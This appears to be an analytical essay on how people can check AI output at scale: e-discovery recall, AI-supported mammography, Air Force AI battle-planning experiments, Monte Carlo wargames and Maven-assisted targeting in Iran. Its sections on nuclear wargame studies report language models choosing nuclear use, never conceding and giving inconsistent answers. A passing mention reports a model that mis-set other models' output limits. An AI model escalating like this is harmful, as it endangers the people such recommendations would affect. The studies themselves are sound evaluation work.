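|---|---|---|
| Selected documents | 120 | 224 |
| Relevant documents among them | 47 | 64 |
| Documents set aside | 880 | 776 |
| Relevant documents among them | 26 | 9 |
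| Recall | 64% | 88% |
| Precision | 39% | 29% |

The sample of discarded documents gives an estimate of recall for the whole collection. The team set aside about 39,600 documents. If 26 in every 880 were relevant, it missed about 1,170. The selected documents in the sample suggest that it found about 2,115, so:

recall = 2,115 / (2,115 + 1,170) ≈ 64%

Only 3% of the discarded documents were relevant, but relevant documents made up just 7.3% of the collection, so discarding everything unread would have given an error rate of only 7.3% in the discard pile. An organisation that samples the items its filter passed over should therefore compare the number of misses with the number of finds. The estimate of the team's recall is also rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 75%, because it is based on only 73 relevant documents.

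The team's own quality check reported a recall of 100%. In *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary in the legal trade press, Cameron explains that the check could not detect relevant documents that a human reviewer had wrongly rejected. Those rejections also went back into the software as training examples.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the reviewers had rejected most of the missing documents after the ranking software selected them. The software had selected about 71 of the 73 relevant documents, although it did so by selecting three-quarters of the collection, and the reviewers rejected about 24 of those 71. When Cormack and Grossman let the same reviewers overrule the language model, its recall fell to 59.5%, slightly below the team's.

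They conclude that the language model is comparable to the older methods, not better. They also report that their own ten-year-old method matched it after learning from 2,000 human decisions, which people would have needed 50 to 65 hours to make at the team's pace. Both sides have an interest in the result, but the reanalysis is convincing on accuracy because it compares the methods on the same task. The language model saves a lot of human time, but how much depends on how many of the documents it selected people then read. Reading all of them, about 10,000, would add roughly 250 to 330 hours to the original 18.

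It is also uncertain whether the rejected documents were relevant. The expert disagreed with 61% of the team's selections, and such disagreements are common. One measure of agreement is the number of documents that both reviewers call relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them does. In the studies of professional reviewers that Cormack and Grossman cite, it ranged from 16% to 35%. When an archivist judged the same documents twice, at different times, agreement with the earlier judgement was only 60–81%.

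The expert also changed his mind about ten of the 151 documents he had marked irrelevant after he saw the language model's reasons for selecting them. Keeling presents this as AI helping an expert find what he had missed. Cameron replies that it might be automation bias, because no second expert checked whether the reasons were correct or merely persuasive. The researchers also didn't show him arguments against the documents he had marked relevant.

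### Mammograms that one radiologist reads

Doctors can check mammogram readings more reliably, because they can usually confirm a cancer with a tissue sample. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. A randomised trial there tested whether AI could identify which ones needed only one reader.

The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first looked at the examination without the marks. Every examination still had at least one human reader, and radiologists made the final decisions. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the software failed to score 306 examinations, which then went through the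 normal procedure.

In the interim results, covering about 80,000 women, radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group. Assuming a rate of 50 examinations an hour, the researchers estimated that this saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. They did not measure the time saved directly.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for about 106,000 women. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a correct all-clear, was 98.5% in both groups.

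To count misses, the researchers followed the women for up to two years and recorded interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, or 12% fewer with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more, so the AI procedure passed. Showing this took 106,000 women and years of follow-up because interval cancers are rare, with only about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other.

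The trial doesn't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks, so the marks may have helped a single reader find cancers they would otherwise have missed. It also took place at one reading centre, with mostly experienced radiologists. In the interim results, the AI group had 60 cancers at the earliest, non-invasive stage, compared with 38 in the control group. Some of these might never have harmed the patient, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. But detection also rose in routine screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports an increase from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations when Denmark's programme introduced AI, while radiologists' workload fell by a third.

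Radiologists in the experiment described earlier often followed wrong suggestions from a computer. Lång and colleagues designed their procedure to exploit that tendency. They expected a high score to make radiologists more alert and a low score to make them less likely to raise false alarms. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the bias did no visible harm by that measure. Lång and colleagues warn, however, that radiologists could come to rely on the software too much over time.

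This procedure could never have cut the readings by much more than half, since every examination still needed one. If the number of women doubled, so would the work. A larger saving would require leaving some examinations to the software alone, and the interim results show why that is tempting:

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 |

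About two-thirds of all readings in the AI group were of examinations with scores of 1 to 7, and these readings detected six of the 244 cancers. Without them, the workload would have fallen by about 81% instead of 44%.

The trial didn't test this, and it cannot show how many more cancers the radiologists missed in the examinations with low scores. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial in which AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 0.98). Radiologists read the same examinations in that trial, so no woman depended on the software alone.

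### What made the replacements testable

All three fields reduced a complicated judgement to a choice about each item: keep or discard, relevant or irrelevant, recall the woman for more tests or give her the all-clear. People can then count the wrong choices, provided they have a source for the right answers.

| Field | Source of right answers | How people find misses |
|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | Simulated events and well-understood decays | Random events and overlapping triggers |
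| Document review | An expert's opinion | A random sample of discarded documents |
| Mammography | Tissue samples | Cancers diagnosed after an all-clear |

Document review has the weakest source and had the least reliable validation. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval but would not settle disagreements about which documents are relevant.

The data also have to be stable enough for a past error rate to apply to new data. Z bosons decay in the same way every year, so physicists can use them repeatedly to track changes in the detector. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms to test updated software on women whose outcomes they already know. Lawyers have to start again with each case because each has its own documents and definition of relevance. Cormack and Grossman warn that even within one case, the 45,004 opioid documents may not represent the full collection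 of 1.4 million.

An AI system trained on a reviewer's verdicts can learn what passes review, whereas protons don't adapt to what the trigger keeps. If the system does learn this, a catch rate measured before that training would overstate the share of errors the reviewer catches afterward.

### Where open-ended analysis differs

Suppose a company asks an AI agent why its sales fell. The agent decides which records to use, which to exclude as errors and which explanations to test. If it never considers the right explanation, reviewers can't find it by sampling the ones the agent rejected. An expert might also be unable to judge the answer right or wrong, since several defensible analyses can disagree. The agent's error rate on last month's questions may be a poor guide to its accuracy on this one, especially if the company has since switched to a new model.

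Cameron makes a similar point about legal work. The software that sorts documents also writes summaries and chronologies, and lawyers rely on these in live cases without any comparable test, because no answer key exists for a chronology. Citations help only a little, because they show that the software used the right document but not that it interpreted it correctly. The evidence in medicine is similarly uneven. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI flags findings for a doctor to review, rather than from open-ended diagnosis.

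A company can still test parts of an open-ended analysis. If the agent sorted 10,000 customer complaints by cause before drawing its conclusion, people can check a sample of the sorted complaints and estimate recall and precision for each cause. But this check would not reveal a badly designed analysis, such as the experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set other models' output limit too low.

The company can also test the agent with simulated signals, as the physicists did. It could alter a copy of its sales data as if a competitor had cut prices in one region, then see whether the agent finds the effect. Repeating the test with different effects would show how often the agent finds them, though only for the kinds of effect that somebody thought to plant.

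Unlike the physicists, who can never recover a discarded collision, the company can keep the original data, along with the agent's code and a log of what the agent excluded. If a conclusion later looks doubtful, someone can repeat the analysis with different choices.

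## Trials of AI military planning and large-scale wargame simulation

A military planning problem may have several defensible answers, and nobody finds out how the rejected plans would have turned out. The US Air Force has still tried to measure how often AI-generated plans are sound, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams build tools for one step of battle planning, and military staff work on invented problems with and without the tools.

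### Ten plans in eight seconds

In DASH-2, in 2025, staff had to decide which of the available aircraft and weapons should strike a given set of targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff produced three courses of action (military plans that assign forces and steps to reach an objective) in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The tools were therefore about 400 times as fast per plan. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, adds that two software vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

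Checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each takes 100 hours, so each vendor's output would have kept 100 reviewers busy for an hour. One minute is optimistic, because General Claude described the errors as subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in certain weather, and a reviewer needs expertise and time to notice them.

However, nobody needs to check all 6,000 plans. That is 300 for each problem, and a commander will use only one. A person could check three candidates per problem, at one minute each, in the same hour that the software needed to produce all 6,000. People could then review every plan that takes effect. But the software would choose which three they saw, and choosing among three offers little protection if they all have the same flaw.

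One of Henley's figures suggests that shared flaws were common. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%, so at least two-thirds of the invalid recommendations had the same cause. Three candidates would all be invalid only 2.7% of the time if errors were independent, but at least 20% of the time if the flaw spoiled every candidate for one problem in five.

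A shared cause also makes the flaw easy to find. A random sample of 15 recommendations would have a 96% chance of including at least one affected by the flaw. Checking the sample would take 15 minutes, and one correction to the system would fix the rest. If the reviewer recognised the error, this approach would in this case do more good than 100 hours of item-by-item review.

Henley reports that the software's accuracy was "on par" with people's, while General Claude said not all the AI's plans were viable. Both statements can be true, because people make invalid plans too, but the Air Force published no error rate for the staff in DASH-2. Even at equal accuracy, the software would produce many more invalid plans. If people and software were both right 70% of the time, three human plans would include about one invalid plan, and 6,000 machine solutions would include 1,800. General Claude expected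 the error rate to fall once developers had more than two weeks to write the software, but said people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

### Can people check plans better than they make them?

DASH-3, held later in 2025, required fuller plans that included support such as refuelling and the suppression of air defences. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best machine's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people. People took about 19 minutes, while the machines took less than a minute.

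The Air Force did not publish how many plans these percentages cover, what made a plan valid, who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which came from a machine. It also gave no average across the tools. Seven teams took part, and the best of seven scores can be high just by luck. If all seven tools were equally good, with 85% of their plans valid in the long run, and the judges scored 20 plans from each, there would be a 74% chance that at least one tool scored 95% or more.

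The human score is also hard to interpret. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind DASH, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put staff under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant had only two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. Participants received about 20 pages of briefing documents and often forgot or misremembered them under pressure. The developers of the 97% tool, by contrast, had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance so that their software could use it. Experienced staff working on familiar problems would probably do much better than 48%.

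The machine's test may also have been easier than a real operation. The simulation did not fully include weather, so people added events such as airfield closures by hand. The machine may therefore have rarely had to choose a sensor for bad weather, the task in General Claude's example of a subtle error.

Even with these caveats, the result casts doubt on human approval as a safeguard. The staff presumably thought the plans they submitted would work, so they failed to recognise the faults in about half of them. If the same people had to approve the machine's plans, they might well pass the few bad ones and reject some of the good ones, because plans are hard to judge even when there are not many to review.

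Checking a plan can still be easier than making one. A person who forgets to allow for a tanker aircraft may notice its absence in someone else's plan, and software can check fuel and missile ranges against a specification. People would then have more time to judge whether the plan serves the commander's purpose. The published DASH results compare how well people and machines produce plans, but they don't measure how many of the machine's invalid plans the staff would have caught.

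### Joining the steps together

Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. Ohlund said none of the tools in DASH-3 was ready for operational use. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three steps in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool identified possible actions against a target, the next chose weapons or other capabilities, and the last built a plan around them.

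Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in the same time with the tools. That leaves about ten minutes for each, including any checking. The article gives no figures for validity, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

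Validity matters more when one tool's output becomes another's input. Suppose each step is right 97% of the time, errors are independent and any error spoils the plan. Three steps would produce a sound plan 91% of the time, and 13 steps only 67%. A reviewer who sees only the finished plan might also have to spot a mistake made ten steps earlier. Checks between steps would catch mistakes sooner, but each would take more of the reviewers' time.

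At MASH, the staff also tested the tools' decision logic and reported its limitations to developers who sat directly behind them. This is a more promising use of people's time than correcting individual plans, because a corrected rule improves every later plan. Elizabeth Frost, who led the work for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that the number and quality of the plans rose remarkably in the second week. The Air Force gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better software and how much from practice.

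The validity of plans may become harder to measure. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which covers a later DASH experiment, gives no speed or validity figures. In it, Ohlund describes a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but judges will find it harder to agree on which plans are valid.

### A month of war in four minutes

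One way to judge a plan without an answer key is to simulate what happens if someone follows it. In a wargame, people or software make decisions for each side in an invented conflict, and a referee or computer model works out the results. In November 2025 the Air Force asked companies whether they could run such simulations up to 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a 30-day campaign would take about 4.3 minutes:

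30 × 24 × 60 minutes / 10,000 = 4.32 minutes

The 10,000 figure in the U.S. Air Force's *RFI* (2025) refers to speed, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* took it to mean as many as 10,000 simulations for every decision. The Air Force also wanted large numbers of runs. It imagined software that would pause at important moments and show a commander summaries drawn from "millions of possible branches".

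One copy of the simulator would take more than eight years to finish a million 30-day runs, even at 4.3 minutes each. A thousand copies could finish them in three days. A person who looked at each run for one minute would need almost 16,700 hours. In April 2026 the Air Force said it did not intend to ask for formal proposals, so the 10,000-fold speed remains a goal.

The Air Force first used its new wargaming system, WarMatrix, operationally the month before. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), more than 150 participants spent two weeks on the game and completed just over six moves, each covering 24 hours of simulated war. The game therefore ran slower than real time, but this shows little about the speed of the software because people have to discuss what to do between moves. The Air Force gave no figure for the software's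 speed.

Commanders' discussions would limit the speed of any simulator. If they met for an hour to decide each day's move, a 30-day campaign would take 30 hours of meetings and only four minutes of computing. To produce thousands of runs, the organisers have to take people out of most of the decisions. The Air Force asked for one kind of game in which people take part in the decisions, so that observers can study how they improvise and cope with confusion. It also asked for a second kind, in which software explores many possibilities while people supervise from outside, with a full log and the power to override a result.

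WarMatrix is also meant to shorten wargame preparation. The presentation U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix* says an older wargame takes 12 to 18 months and claims a 70–80% reduction in development time. If that applied to the whole process, a game would take about two and a half to five and a half months. The slides don't explain how the reduction was measured.

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) have gone further in replacing human players. Normally an analyst writes down how each force should behave, codes those instructions into a military simulator called AFSIM and examines the output. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes giving the analyst's role to a language model, which works in a loop with the simulator. The test scenario has two friendly players and one enemy, each of which can be a person or a model. The team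 has set up a new scenario in less than two weeks. Bob Chalmers, the team's technical lead, imagines an AI staff officer testing thousands of variations of a plan instead of a few.

The laboratory is also building software to interpret why players acted as they did. This would help a person follow a single game, but each explanation would be more AI output that somebody might need to check.

### What to review when nobody reads the runs

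Running a simulation many times with different random events is called the Monte Carlo method. It gives an estimate of how often a plan succeeds, and the random error in that estimate is easy to calculate. If a share p of n runs ends in victory, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 50% and n = 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 53%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

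A mistake in the model doesn't shrink in this way. Suppose a plan would really succeed half the time, but a wrong rule about supply raises its success rate in the simulation to 58%. The last column combines both kinds of error, as the square root of the sum of their squares:

| Runs | Random error (percentage points) | Error from the wrong rule | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 8 | 9.4 |
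| 1,000 | 1.6 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 8 | 8.0 |

After the first 1,000 runs, another 999,000 bring the estimate barely closer to the truth. They also narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer, so a commander who sees only the result and its interval would have more reason to trust it. For a simple success rate, limiting the number of runs therefore sacrifices little accuracy, and the time is better spent finding the wrong rule.

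*What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (Chretien, 2026) describes using AI to help turn a board game about military logistics into a computer program, then running 1,000 campaigns. Chretien is a retired US Army officer who specialised in modelling and simulation. The program's first version measured supply routes in straight lines, even through mountains, a fault that would have affected every run using that rule.

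Chretien looked for implausible behaviour, traced it to an assumption or a clash between rules, changed the program and ran the campaigns again. This also exposed "ghost trucks" and artificial stalemates. Some decisions that looked irrational made sense once he understood the supply constraints. He found the errors and absurd outcomes more valuable than the final win rates. The program tested a game's design, so it provides no evidence about a real war, but a military simulation could contain the same kinds of faults.

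Reviewers should start with the model's rules, which they can test with cases where the answer is obvious. An army without fuel should stop moving, and two identical sides should each win about half the time.

Assumptions are harder to test because many of them concern things the model leaves out. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis division, said in November 2026 that the service doesn't really know how to include the fog of war, even for its own side. He hopes AI imitations of commanders and operators might help (Losey 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Until they do, simulated orders will probably arrive and make sense more often than real ones, which would favour complicated plans.

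WarMatrix's input database covers 22,000 platforms, such as aircraft and ships, with 1.2 million data points. Checking them all at one minute each would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. But people can check them once for all later runs, and most values will make little difference to any particular result. Analysts can vary each uncertain input across its plausible range and see how much the outcome changes. An expert should spend a week on a missile's hit rate if varying it changes the chance of victory by 30 percentage points, but a rough figure for a truck's top speed is enough if varying it doesn't affect the outcome.

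Varying one input at a time can miss the effects of combinations. A closed port and a fuel shortage might each be harmless alone but together end the campaign. Twenty inputs, each with a high and a low value, have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and covering them is a much better reason to want a million runs than greater precision. Large numbers of runs also help to find rare disasters, since a thousand runs have only a 63% chance of including an outcome that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

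People can read a few individual runs, starting with outliers such as the fastest defeats and the most lopsided victories. An outlier may be a programming error or a real danger that nobody had considered, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which. Reviewers should also read some runs chosen at random, because modeling supply lines as straight might make every campaign slightly too easy without making any of them look strange.

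Finally, somebody has to check the summary, because it might hide rare disasters. Two plans can have the same average losses when one always loses a few ships and the other usually loses none but occasionally loses the whole fleet. Software that condenses a million branches into five pictures might group the loss of the fleet with ordinary defeats. Reviewers could test for this by adding runs with known disasters to the results and checking whether the summary shows them.

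These checks are most convincing for the physical parts of a war, because reviewers can compare the simulation with missile tests and fuel records. They have no comparable data for an enemy government's decisions. When language models simulate those decisions, reviewers have to ask whether the decisions match those people would make, and even whether they stay the same when the simulation is repeated.

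### Language models with nuclear weapons

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how far each model went, as a share of the games it played:

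| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. The ranking of the models is less certain. Each appeared only 14 times, counting games against itself as two appearances, so the gap between 86% and 64% is three appearances and could easily be chance.

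The 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, which one determined person could read in 55 hours at the average adult's speed. But the outcomes can mislead even in a set this small. The simulator sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way. Payne explains this in the main text, but several of the paper's footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war. Anyone who reviews a simulation from its outcomes needs a log that separates the players' decisions from the simulator's.

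*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected 380,560 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. Nobody could have read them all, so the researchers made the questions multiple-choice and used a program to record the answers, leaving fewer than 1% for people to sort out. In crises, each model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of its answers, and chose to use them in less than 2%.

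The fixed options made the answers easy to count but sometimes left out what a model would have recommended. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and 39% of answers about other nuclear policy. Two experts read the 136 answers in this sample and could usually match the models' alternatives to one of the original options, though many of the alternatives came with conditions.

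The models were also inconsistent. Each received every question five times, with the options in random order, and gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two planners who ask the same question a minute apart could therefore get very different recommendations. Repeated runs would at least reveal the disagreement, so in this case more output improves review.

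Small changes in the set-up can affect results more than chance does. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a game in which launching a nuclear weapon guarantees victory and the opponent cannot retaliate. In a version where the model's side was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a more even contest, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in either language.

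An instruction about how to reason had a similar effect. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do all its analysis in English, the launch rate in the already-won game rose from 40% to 93%, even though the prompt was already in English. With 30 runs for each condition, the standard error of the 40% figure is about nine points, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce this rise. A reviewer examining the game's map, weapons and rules would probably have thought the instruction too trivial to check.

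The objective given to the models may matter as much. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border dispute game in which AI players avoided war in two versions, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in a third version, where that side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that the objectives of a game, rather than the models' dispositions, may cause the escalation in other studies. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu as Payne's did, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

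Cheap simulation is well suited to settling this. An experiment could vary whether players have an explicit objective and whether they choose moves freely or from a menu, and run each of the four combinations 100 times. Each factor could then be tested by comparing two groups of 200 games, and the standard error of the difference in their rates of nuclear use would be at most five percentage points. If having an objective raised nuclear use by 20 points, the experiment would almost certainly detect it. A program could classify the free moves, and people could check a sample of its classifications. League and Dawson complain that most of the analytic wargames they have reviewed lack proper statistics and control conditions, mainly because human players are expensive. Using AI players removes that constraint.

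### Can a model stand in for a person?

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that language models will ever conduct a matrix wargame as a professional would. In these games, players argue for what their actions should achieve. Better statistics would not answer Cohen's objection, because the games exist to study human decisions. People bring grudges and friendships, forget things and care about survival, whereas a model generates the best output it can for the goal it has been given. Cohen adds that designers of good wargames often learn more from how the players reach a decision than from who wins, and win rates don't record how decisions were reached.

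Some evidence supports this view. Jensen and colleagues cite a simulated US–China crisis in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts. According to Payne, the models in that study also failed to reflect meaningful differences between the opponents they faced. Niewood's imitation commanders would need to get such differences right, but nobody can check them against the decisions a Chinese general would make in a war that hasn't happened.

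The objection is much weaker for other uses. A model doesn't need human emotions to test whether a port can handle enough fuel, or to search for an enemy move that would defeat a plan. If the move is physically possible, it exposes a weakness even if no human enemy would have thought of it. League and Dawson also argue that governments will increasingly use AI to inform real decisions, so a realistic wargame needs AI advisers. Human players are also imperfect substitutes for real leaders, because playing a game makes them more willing to act than leaders are in real crises.

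Cohen's argument is most persuasive when someone uses the runs to estimate how likely a real government is to escalate. Ohlund saw an advantage in DASH-3 because "the computer does not forget", but a simulated leader who remembers every page of a briefing is unlike the person it represents. Researchers could measure such differences by having people and models play the same scenarios. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and they recommend collecting some.

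## AI-assisted targeting in war

US forces have used AI to help choose targets in Iran since 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked the country. Unlike in the DASH experiments and the simulated wars, a bad plan can harm people, and an approval cannot be withdrawn after the missile hits. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), officers are supposed to review every target before a strike. People disagree about how much that review can achieve at the speed of this war.

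### From sensor data to a strike order

The main US targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 as a way to find objects in drone footage. As CSIS describes it, a strike goes through roughly these steps:

1. Maven puts data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
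2. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts are responsible for checking the labels.
3. A user selects a target. The software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user orders the strike in the same program and watches its effects on video.

Klare reports that since late 2024 commanders have been able to ask a language model for a list of, for example, missile batteries ranked by importance, and to get a new list within minutes of a strike. The model was Anthropic's Claude, which, according to The New York Times (2026), helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

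People check at least two things, the label and the decision to strike, and a correct label is little evidence that the strike is right. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that the attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The software had found a real vehicle, but checking the label would not have shown who was inside.

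### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Much of that saving could have come from faster data collection rather than less human judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that before such software, people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If those percentages applied to the 2003 cell, its 2,000 staff did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people with no data to collect would then have a third of the old cell's time for analysis. The estimate is crude, because Cukor was speaking generally and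 many of the 2,000 probably had other jobs. But it suggests that faster data collection may not explain the whole reduction. If it doesn't, either the software took over some of the analysis or people did less of it.

CSIS gives no count of wrong targets for either cell. An exercise also can't show how many civilians a faster process would have harmed.

### One target every 86 seconds

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The total had passed 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The White House said all were legitimate military targets, although news organisations reported damage to civilian buildings.

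On the first day, the average interval was:

86,400 seconds / 1,000 targets ≈ 86 seconds

This is the time between strikes, not the time anyone spent checking a target. A factory that finishes a car every minute doesn't build each car in a minute. The average checking time depends on how many people share the work and when they start:

time per target = reviewers × hours each one works / number of targets

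The same 1,000 strikes are compatible with very different amounts of checking. The staffing figures here are invented:

| Reviewers | When they check | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The day of the strikes, for 24 hours without a break | 86 seconds |
| 20 | One eight-hour shift | 10 minutes |
| 200 | One eight-hour shift | 96 minutes |
| 20 | Thirty eight-hour shifts before the war | 4.8 hours |

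The 86-second figure would apply only if a single person had to approve everything on the day.

There is some evidence that targets were checked earlier. US officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* But the military added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the attack, and officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that the order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February. According to the summary of their account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, a task that had once taken hours. This suggests that checks became much shorter, but the account doesn't include how long a reviewer spent on one target.

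The first day does not represent the rest of the campaign either. Between 5 March and the White House count, US forces struck about 340 targets a day. That period was longer, but planners had probably struck many of their best-prepared targets first, so reviewers may have had less earlier work to rely on for the later ones.

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call quoted an intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant in Gaza, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The claim comes from anonymous officers, and it concerns a different army and system from the American campaign in Iran, and individual people rather than mostly fixed sites. It shows what nominal review could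 look like, but it is not evidence of how long Americans spent checking targets in Iran.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Other reports put the toll as high as 175. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to use in this war, according to Just Security.

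The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been inside the base. Satellite images described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. A Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times found that it also had its own website. A US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Central Command then used coordinates based on the outdated data, according to people briefed on a preliminary US inquiry who were cited in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*.

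A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. In the mission's view, US forces aimed at the building without properly verifying what it was, and it rejected the possibility that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The United States did not answer the mission's letters.

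In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that the mistake was due to human error in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. By September, officials involved in the inquiry listed overreliance on AI as a cause, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

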